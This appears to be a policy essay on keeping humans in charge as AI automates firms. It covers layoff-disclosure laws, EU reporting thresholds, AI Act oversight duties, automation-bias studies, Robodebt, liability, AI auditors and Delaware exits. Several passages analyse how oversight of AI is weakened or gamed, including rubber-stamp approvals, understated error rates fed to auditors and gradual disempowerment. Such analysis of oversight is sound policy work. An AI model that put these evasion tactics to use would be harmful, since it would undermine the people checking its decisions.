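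American employers must warn the authorities before large layoffs. Since March 2025, New York State's form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among those companies.

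Companies gave a different account elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons US employers give for job cuts. In its figures, employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 and for 142,393 in the same months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts that year (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

Neither source measures what AI did, because both record what employers chose to report. A company that tells investors it is replacing staff with AI may sound efficient, even if it is cutting costs because sales are poor. The same company gains nothing by ticking a box on a state form to say so, and may attract questions from politicians. The cause can also be ambiguous. If a firm dismisses 200 people after losing a contract and then uses AI to avoid rehiring them when business recovers, an honest manager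 could leave the box empty.

An employer that cuts jobs slowly enough never has to file the form. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) lists the main triggers for a mass layoff: within 30 days, an employer lays off at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 if they make up 33 percent of the staff at the site. If the shrinking firm were in New York and cut its 2,100 jobs evenly over five years, it would lose 35 people a month and never meet either condition. Even three months of cuts added together, 105 people, would be only about a quarter of the staff left at the end of the five years.

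Giella counts three states that now require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs. California joined them with a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the law requires extra information when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff but does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties. Because the thresholds are unchanged, the law misses the same gradual cuts.

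Regular reporting would reveal more. In June 2026 both houses of New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). A firm that shrank to 300 employees would still have to file, whether it had dismissed people or not replaced those who left. In late August the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

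US Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require listed companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on layoffs due to AI and on jobs they left unfilled because of it. Unfilled jobs matter because a company can shrink without layoffs by not replacing workers who retire. They are also the hardest to check, since a vacancy that a company never advertises leaves no record.

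### How the shrinking firm escapes European reporting

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive covers much more than AI. It requires companies to describe their effects on the environment and on people, including workers and customers, and to explain how environmental and social matters affect their business. It originally applied to companies that met at least two of three thresholds: a balance sheet of 25 million euros, turnover of 50 million euros, and 250 employees (Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*).

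In February 2026 the EU sharply reduced the number of companies that must report, through an "Omnibus", a law that amends several others at once. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) requires reports only from companies with more than 450 million euros in turnover and an average of more than 1,000 employees during the year. Member states have until March 19, 2027 to write this into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

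The table applies both versions to the shrinking firm, assuming it has no staff abroad, does not belong to a larger group and has a balance sheet above 25 million euros.

| Average employees | Turnover above 450 million euros | More than 1,000 employees | Must report under the new rule | Must report under the old rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1,001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
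| 1,000 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 300 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The firm's duty to report ends after 1,400 of the 2,100 job cuts, although its turnover is still a third above the limit. Under the old rule it would have had to report even with no employees, because its turnover and balance sheet would have met two of the three tests. If the firm belonged to a group, the parent company would have to report whenever the whole group exceeded both limits.

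The EU could have used turnover alone, as it does for foreign companies. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* says the rule for non-EU companies depends on turnover of more than 450 million euros within the EU, and it mentions no minimum number of employees. An American company that sold insurance in Europe almost entirely through AI could therefore have to report when an equally automated German competitor did not.

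Headcount also determines which suppliers can withhold information. Companies that must report often need data from their suppliers, but suppliers with no more than 1,000 employees, whatever their turnover, may now refuse to provide anything beyond a voluntary standard. If a large insurer hands its claims to a 60-person contractor that runs on AI, the contractor can refuse to answer most of the questions about those claims that the insurer asks for its sustainability report. The insurer can still ask for other purposes, such as managing its own risks, but it doesn't have to publish those answers.

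Companies above both limits may still omit know-how and technological information that counts as a trade secret, provided they disclose that they have used the exemption and reconsider it every year. The EU also dropped its plan to raise the standard for auditors' checks from "limited" to "reasonable" assurance, the level that applies to financial accounts. For reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the report is right, while for limited assurance the auditor does less work and states only that nothing suggested it was wrong.

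Companies must explain how their business depends on key intangible resources, which could include an AI model or the data behind it. These explanations could have been especially informative about AI, but the duty has the same two limits, so it stops applying to a company that replaces nearly all its staff with such a model.

### The case against more reports

The EU defends the cuts on cost grounds. The directive's preamble cites *The future of European competitiveness*, Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission, which identified sustainability reporting as a major source of regulatory burden. The preamble also describes small suppliers receiving disproportionate requests for data. The EU kept the duty for the largest companies because they have the greatest effects on people and can best afford to report.

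That reasoning supports a size limit, but not one based on headcount. The shrinking firm has the same turnover as before and only 300 people to pay, so it can probably afford a report more easily than a labour-intensive manufacturer with 1,001 staff and thin margins. Its effects on its own workforce are now smaller, which is a fair reason to let it skip the pages about workers, but not the pages about customers.

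The risk that disclosure becomes box-ticking is a more serious objection than its cost. Staff who write reports rarely decide how the company uses AI, and a manager can approve hundreds of pages without changing how it is used. The few facts that matter are also hard to find in a long report. The European Commission has promised to remove the least important items from its reporting standards and to prefer numbers to narrative. This could help readers as well as companies, since numbers are easier to compare and to prove wrong.

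AI weakens the argument that disclosure costs too much and strengthens the argument that it becomes box-ticking. AI can assemble a report from a company's own records in hours, so extra pages cost almost nothing to produce, and a long report no longer shows that anyone at the company thought about the subject. The same problem affects the statements that boards of public benefit corporations write about their own progress. Investors who want something more specific have to ask for it, and few shareholders supported the proposals for AI reports that came to a vote in 2026.

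### Assessments before a system goes live

The EU's AI Act avoids the headcount problem because its disclosure duty depends on what an AI system does. *Article 27* requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use most high-risk systems. Lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must do the same. All of them must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

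If the shrinking firm sold health insurance and used AI to set prices, it would have the same duty to carry out an assessment whether it had 2,400 employees or none. If it sold machine tools, it would normally never have to carry one out.

The main reader of an assessment is a regulator. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, organisations must send their results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database that is largely open to the public, but a private insurer does not have to publish anything. A regulator that can investigate is a better reader than a customer with no time, but customers cannot check whether the regulator read the assessment.

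The duty has not started yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved its start date from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The law has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law also lets organisations reuse parts of the assessments they already make under data protection law, which saves work but makes copying easier.

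Older systems get a further exemption. A private organisation that starts using a system before the new date needs to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly. A bank that installs credit-scoring software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may never have to assess it. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

Canada has more experience with such assessments. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or help make administrative decisions about people. The assessment is a long questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and possible effects. The answers produce a percentage score and one of four impact levels, and the department must publish the result.

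The level determines what else the department has to do. A human must make the final decision at the two highest levels, while the system may decide by itself at the two lowest. These duties apply even if no member of the public reads the assessment, so the Canadian design depends less on public attention than most disclosure laws do.

The department answers the questions about its own system. Suppose its answers give a score of 54 percent, which falls in the third level. If the department reports enough safeguards, it can deduct 15 percent of that score. This lowers the score to about 46 percent, which is in the second level, so the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision. The safeguards may justify this, but the people who describe them also benefit from the lower score.

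By 2025, Canadian departments had published only a few dozen assessments, while the government's first public AI register, launched that November, listed more than 400 systems. Many of those systems draft text or sort documents without making decisions about people, so the directive doesn't cover them. As in New York City, outsiders can't tell from the published lists how many assessments are missing.

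### Publishing AI's share of decisions

None of these laws measures how much control an institution has handed to AI. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They want to detect a loss of human influence early, because the economy could appear to thrive while it happens.

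Companies could easily manipulate the reported share of major decisions made primarily by AI. They would have to decide what counts as a major decision and when AI had "primarily" made it, which gives them the same freedom that New York employers have over hiring tools. If AI drafts a plan to close a factory and the board approves it unchanged after a short discussion, the company will report a human decision. It could also lower AI's share by counting hundreds of small human choices as major decisions.

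Spending is easier to define, because payments leave records at banks and suppliers. Suppose the shrinking firm spends 400 million euros a year on purchases, and an AI system places 160 million euros of those orders without human approval. The firm publishes an unsupervised share of 40 percent. If it then has one employee approve each day's 4,000 orders as a batch, the published share falls to zero, even if she spends only ten minutes on the batch, or 0.15 seconds per order.

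A better measure would test the supervision itself. The firm could publish how long people spend on each approval and how often they reject the AI's proposals, though a low rejection rate may just mean the AI is good. An outside auditor could plant 50 faulty orders among the genuine ones and report how many the approver caught. That figure would be hard to improve without giving approvers more time or better tools.

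Several groups could verify such figures, each with a weakness. Financial auditors already check whether the right person authorised a payment, but the company they audit pays them. A works council could bring in an expert, but the council shrinks as the workforce does. The AI supplier may hold detailed logs, but it has a commercial interest in keeping its customer happy. Public inspectors with a legal right to see the records are the most independent, but the state would have to pay for enough inspectors.

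Access is a problem for all of these audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers usually lease their hiring tools, so neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect the supplier's model and training data. Access is easier when measuring AI's share of spending, because the auditor mostly needs the company's own records of who approved what.

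Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the more value companies lose by following a safeguard, the more reason they have to get around it. Publishing accurate figures has this drawback once customers or regulators punish companies for high numbers. A national statistics office could instead collect the figures in confidence and publish only totals for each industry. Companies would have less reason to lie, and the public would learn whether human control was shrinking, but nobody could use the totals to hold a particular company to account.

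### AI readers

AI could read many of the disclosures that people don't. A newspaper or a union could have it collect every hiring audit, check the arithmetic and list the employers that have published nothing. It could also compare what a company tells investors about AI with what it writes on its layoff notices. A contradiction would give a journalist good reason to ask questions, and finding one by hand across thousands of companies would take months.

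But an AI reader cannot tell from public documents whether an employer without an audit needed one. Companies also adapt to machine readers. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied American company filings after investors began to analyse them with software. Companies whose filings attracted more machine downloads made them easier for software to process and avoided words that a widely used dictionary classed as negative. As with proxy statements, a company can now test draft filings on the AI models its readers use.

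AI's effect on the whole chain depends on which step was weak. Suppose measuring, publishing, acting and responding each succeed 80 percent of the time, but people read and understand only 20 percent of reports. The whole chain then succeeds about 8 percent of the time. If AI reads 95 percent of the reports and gets 90 percent of those right, the success rate rises to 35 percent, although somebody now has to check the AI as well.

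Most of that gain disappears if automation also weakens readers' leverage. If the chance that a reader acts effectively falls from 80 to 20 percent, the chain succeeds only about 9 percent of the time, even with the AI.

AI that reads disclosures would help most when used by someone with legal powers. State auditors in New York reviewed documents that were already public and found problems the city had missed. AI could check every employer in the city this way. An inspector could then demand internal records from employers that had published nothing, while a union or newspaper using the same software could only ask for them.

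## Can the law keep a human in charge of decisions?

Disclosure laws leave an institution free to decide as it likes, but other laws require a person to take part in the decision. This requirement is usually called human oversight, a term that covers three different things.

- **A signature.** A person formally approves the decision, whether or not she has looked into it.
- **The ability to refuse.** A person has the knowledge, time and authority to reject what the AI proposes.
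- **Liability.** A person or company pays damages or a penalty if the decision was wrongful.

An institution can have a person's signature on a decision, a person with the power to refuse it, or someone liable for it, without having the other two. A clerk who clicks "approve" on 400 AI-drafted claim rejections a day supplies only a signature. She could also refuse if she had an hour for each claim and permission to overrule the system. Nobody is liable if neither she nor her employer faces consequences for wrongful rejections.

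### Directors must be people

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires a corporation to have at least one director and every director to be a "natural person", which rules out both companies and software. If the shrinking firm were a Delaware corporation, it could replace its last employee with AI without breaking this rule, but it would still need a human director. The rule guarantees little more than a human's formal approval, because the section doesn't set a minimum time for considering a decision or stop a director from adopting an AI system's recommendation every time.

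The section also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. An AI system is not an officer, an employee or any other person, so a director who acts directly on its advice may not be protected. If an officer asks the system the same question and submits the answer under her own name, the director is probably protected. Companies therefore have a reason to have a person submit the AI's advice to the board, even if that person doesn't check it.

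Founders can also avoid having a board by forming a Delaware limited liability company, which does not need one. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued for about a decade that such a company's operating agreement could commit it to following an algorithm's decisions.

### The duty to monitor

Delaware directors can be personally liable for failing to watch over the company. The duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million to settle claims over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In 1996 a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court settled that directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. The court classed this as disloyalty, which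 a clause in the company's charter cannot excuse.

Most of these claims fail, but two well-known ones survived. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell could sue after contaminated products killed three people, because the board had no procedure for hearing about food safety. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

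A board that let AI run a safety-critical part of the business, and made no arrangement to be told about it, could face such a claim. But the duty mainly concerns breaches of the law. In 2009 a Delaware court refused to extend it to Citigroup directors who had misjudged the risks of subprime mortgages. Using AI that lawfully gives customers worse service is likewise a business matter. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company, not to the people the company harmed.

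Directors elsewhere face even less legal risk. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines the duty to act in the company's best interests in common-law countries such as Britain, Ireland and Australia. Lawsuits over this duty are extraordinarily rare, and board decisions to adopt AI are "pretty watertight" against challenge. A shareholder might win against a director who never considered the company's interests, or who hid an audit showing problems with an AI system while the board was deciding whether to expand its use. The article argues that boards must keep AI agents "on task" and stop them harming the company or the public, but it does not cover agents that go rogue. It is therefore more useful on the decision to adopt an agent than on what directors owe anyone after an agent does something nobody intended.

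### Decisions that software may not make alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

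Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could avoid it by adding an employee who approved whatever the software produced. The European Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender, which then refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An employee's approval at the bank is therefore not enough to avoid Article 22. The judges did not say how often a lender must depart from the score to count as deciding for itself, so a bank could try to protect itself by overriding a few scores.

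In February 2025 the same court ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result. The case began when a phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth 10 euros a month. These rights apply no matter how few people the company employs, but using them takes attention and persistence from someone who has just been turned down.

They also fit single decisions better than continuous activity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who watch and intervene in exceptional cases, and people who only set objectives and review overall results. It argues that approving every action is impossible when an agent plans and carries out a long task. Such an agent may take thousands of steps, none of which significantly affects anyone by itself.

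### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring someone who can refuse to follow an AI system. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system safely. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

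Most of this is not yet in force. For listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the oversight duty and the Act's impact assessments both start on December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duty starts on August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The dates are this late because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The same law weakened organisations' duty to make sure that staff understand AI, and they now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

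The Act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A bank that gives its staff 400 files a day to review may cause more of it than the company that wrote the software. Many organisations also have little evidence of their oversight. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

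| Rule | Signature | Ability to refuse | Liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directors must be natural persons | Yes | No | Only through other duties |
| Duty to monitor | No | No, though the board must receive information | Directors, for bad faith |
| GDPR Article 22 | Often only on request | Partly, since the SCHUFA ruling | The organisation |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | A designated overseer | Yes on paper, from December 2027 | The organisation, through fines |

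### Do reviewers catch the errors?

In 2022 the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and then seek democratic approval.

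More recent experiments suggest that reviewers catch most obvious mistakes but miss most of those that take judgement to spot. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong part of a table, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules of the task. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, though it was only 75 pence. Workers who were sceptical of AI did better. If wrongful claim rejections mostly depend on how a policy is interpreted, the 31 percent figure is the most relevant.

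Professional training only partly protects people from an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of instruction in using AI critically diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the average loss on them was about 23 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3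 to 45.5 percent, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

Reviewers can also pass on a system's bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports an experiment with 528 Americans who chose between equally qualified job applicants. They picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates without AI or with neutral AI, but followed the AI's racial bias when it had one. The EU Policy Lab (2025) describes a study of recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in which overseers were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

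People learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss questions of science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. When participants got feedback after each answer, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the assistant that was always right and 48 percent for the one that was always wrong. An employee who approves claim rejections is closer to the participants without feedback, because she learns of a mistake only if the customer appeals and somebody tells her the outcome.

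Working with AI agents is similar. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues watched 36 people oversee a coding agent. They readily spotted faulty work when a test visibly failed but often missed defects that triggered no warning, and they remained highly confident. Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that listed the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

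*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), by contrast, found that human checkpoints made AI-assisted social science more reliable. It counted a project as a success if the human in charge stopped it because of a design flaw. That is reasonable for research, where a bad study can go unpublished, but a benefits office can't shelve every doubtful claim. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also cautions that most experiments in this field use artificial checking tasks, so the exact percentages may not apply in an office where people know the work and the customers.

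Employers could make human review more effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several known measures, including making reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the AI's, requiring written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and checking a sample of approvals. All of them take time. Suppose the shrinking firm is an insurer that handles a million claims a year, and 20 of its remaining 300 employees each spend 1,600 hours a year reviewing claims. They have less than two minutes per claim. If they review only the 100,000 claims that the AI rejects, they have 19 minutes for each, which is enough to read the file.

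### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government taking people out of a decision, though it used simple software rather than AI. Centrelink, the welfare agency, pays benefits every two weeks, and recipients report their earnings for each fortnight. From 2015 the agency took recipients' annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with these reports. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software would average her earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight and calculate that she had been overpaid.

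Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If she didn't, the agency could charge her based on the average. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million of it.

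Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink compliance officer, told her superiors that the agency was charging people money they did not owe. That March Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the point, and the ruling was not public. A month later the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised how the agency treated recipients but did not call the scheme unlawful.

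A lawsuit finally ended the scheme. Deanna Amato, represented by the publicly funded Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. That November, the government stopped relying on averages alone and, eight days later, conceded that her debt was unlawful. The concession came more than four years after the scheme began and 32 months after Carney's ruling. The government announced refunds in 2020, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. In 2024, an official inquiry found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct, but those who had already left could not be disciplined.

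Ministers and senior officials approved Robodebt, but the agency had removed the employee who could look at a file and see that a student had been unemployed. Amato's leverage came from a court and free legal help, so it would have been the same if Centrelink had employed nobody. Her lawyers could show the mistake with simple division, but an AI model's mistake may be much harder to demonstrate.

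### Making someone pay

If requiring a human signature achieves little and reviewers miss errors, the law could instead hold someone responsible for the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which suggests that people check more carefully when they may have to answer for the result.

Since 2016, Britain has required senior bank managers to accept written responsibility for particular parts of a bank. Regulators can fine them if something goes wrong there and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Five years later, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not properly checking that the supplier was ready. Legislators could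 require a named manager to accept similar responsibility at every institution that uses AI, however many people it employs.

It is hard to say what counts as reasonable when an AI system makes more decisions than anyone can follow. A low standard lets the manager escape blame by showing that she commissioned and read reports, while a high one may leave her blamed for something she could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

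Strict liability avoids this problem because the injured person need not prove that anyone was careless. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that AI systems have no intentions, so the law should judge what they do by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, proposed strict liability for harm from the most dangerous AI systems, with compulsory insurance and extra damages to account for disasters too large for any company to pay for. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, makes software producers strictly liable for defects that cause injury, property damage or loss of data. It does not cover a wrongly refused loan. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

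Strict liability compensates people but does not keep a human in charge. Suppose the insurer's 20 reviewers cost 1.6 million euros a year and prevent wrongful rejections that would cost it 1 million euros in compensation. Even if it is liable for every error, the insurer saves 600,000 euros a year by dismissing the reviewers and paying the customers. Most customers may be satisfied with that, but the insurer then has nobody who can refuse. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, expects institutions to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. He would reserve some important decisions for people even if they decide no better than AI, because people who stop making decisions lose the ability to make them. He supports this with a simulation whose timescales depend on his own assumptions, but the doctors and programmers who oversee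 AI today did learn their work by doing it.

### Could AI auditors do the checking?

An AI auditor could examine all million claims without tiring and would cost far less than 20 employees. It could also understand decisions too complex for a human reviewer. AI auditing is the best answer to the evidence on human error, and it may well be the right way to find mistakes.

One weakness of using several AI auditors is that they may make the same mistakes. Three auditors that each miss 10 percent of errors would together miss only one in a thousand if their mistakes were independent, but still 10 percent if they shared the same blind spots. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that review scientific papers. Human reviewers are inconsistent, but their errors partly cancel out, and a trick that fools one of them does not work on the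 others. A company that learns how to satisfy a widely used AI auditor can do so wherever that auditor is used.

An auditor also needs accurate information about the system it checks. In a simulated review task in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), some reviewers were told that 3 percent of drafts were defective when the true rate was 30 percent. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of cases. Reviewers who knew the true rate always checked something and let no wrong figure through. A company that understates its error rate to its auditor could therefore weaken the audit without touching the auditor's software.

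Who appoints and pays the auditor matters as much as how capable it is. If the company under review hires the AI auditor, as it does its financial auditor, the AI's supplier has a reason to please the company so that it renews the contract. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories hired their own auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

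A regulator could do the same with AI auditors, funding them through a levy on companies that deploy AI and assigning models from suppliers with no stake in the system under review. The same arrangement could be used for the AI delegates that might vote for fund investors. People would still have to check the auditors, but a small sample would be enough. Suppose the regulator's staff decide a random 500 of the insurer's 100,000 rejected claims afresh each year, without seeing what the AI or its auditor concluded. If 2 percent of the rejections are wrong, the sample will contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 10,000. At an hour per claim, this takes one person about four months. The check works only if a person with enough time can still judge the decisions correctly, and if the regulator can order the insurer to reopen the other rejections.

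## Who enforces these duties if companies move and governments need people less?

A regulator can order an insurer to reopen wrongly rejected claims only while the law gives it that power and covers that insurer. A company can escape such a law by moving its legal home, and the legislature can repeal or weaken the law for everyone, as the EU did with its reporting rules. If the duty is in the company's charter or bylaws instead, the people who control the company can amend them, as xAI's did when they ended its benefit status.

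A company can escape only some rules by moving. American courts apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to its internal affairs, meaning relations between its shareholders, directors and officers, even if it has no office there. A company can therefore change its directors' duties by filing papers in another state, usually after a shareholder vote. It can't escape employment law, consumer law or the EU's AI Act this way, because those apply where people work or buy. The reforms most exposed to a move are public purposes in charters, controlling trusts and directors' duties. In Europe, the European Company and the planned EU Inc., both EU-wide company forms, create a similar problem for workers' seats on boards.

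### Nine shares or $34 billion

In January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, struck down Tesla's $56 billion pay package for Elon Musk. Richard Tornetta, the shareholder who sued, owned nine shares. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas that June. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, but by then Texas had changed its law to attract more companies.

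Texas Senate Bill 29, *relating to the formation, governance, and internal management of domestic entities*, took effect in May 2025. It lets a listed company require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, alone or together, before they can sue on its behalf. The company can set that minimum as high as 3 percent of its shares, and Tesla adopted the maximum within days. According to 97.9 WEVE, a radio station, 3 percent of Tesla came to about 97 million shares, worth about $34 billion. Large index fund managers could reach that threshold, but an individual saver could not.

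The Texas law also narrows what shareholders can sue over. They must prove that a director's breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Directors who make no attempt to monitor a safety-critical AI system can be liable for bad faith in Delaware, but in Texas they might escape liability unless a shareholder could show that the neglect was intentional.

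A move can also end lawsuits that shareholders have already started. Three groups of Tesla shareholders sued in Delaware after the company announced its plan to move to Texas but before the move took effect. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects Race to the Courthouse* (2026) reports that the Delaware court dismissed all three suits because Tesla's new bylaws required shareholders to bring such claims in Texas courts.

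Southwest Airlines was already a Texas company, so its board could adopt the 3 percent threshold by amending the bylaws. In April 2025 a shareholder with 100 shares demanded that the board take action over its decision to end free checked bags. After Senate Bill 29 took effect, the directors adopted the threshold without a shareholder vote, then rejected his demand. A federal court dismissed his suit in March 2026. Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas’s Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026) explains that he also argued that adopting the threshold was itself a breach of duty, but the court held that he needed 3 percent of the shares to make that claim too.

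### How many companies have left

Few companies have left Delaware, but some are very large. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that moved out between January 2024 and July 1, 2026, and five that moved in. The 33 equal about 1 percent of listed American companies of that size. Twelve left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada, which has long advertised itself as friendly to management and has widened its protections for directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is “DExit” real?* (2026).

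In the first half of 2026, 87 percent of the larger companies that went public still chose to incorporate in Delaware, up from 77 percent in 2025. Measured by market value, Delaware's share was only 7 percent, because Musk's SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion, chose Texas.

Most companies that proposed a move between January 2024 and March 2026 had a controlling shareholder, such as a founder, and worked in technology, including AI, according to Foley & Lardner. When Dell left for Texas, Michael Dell held 78 percent of the votes. Other shareholders can sometimes stop a move. The aircraft maker Archer Aviation won only 31 percent support for its plan in June 2026 and stayed in Delaware.

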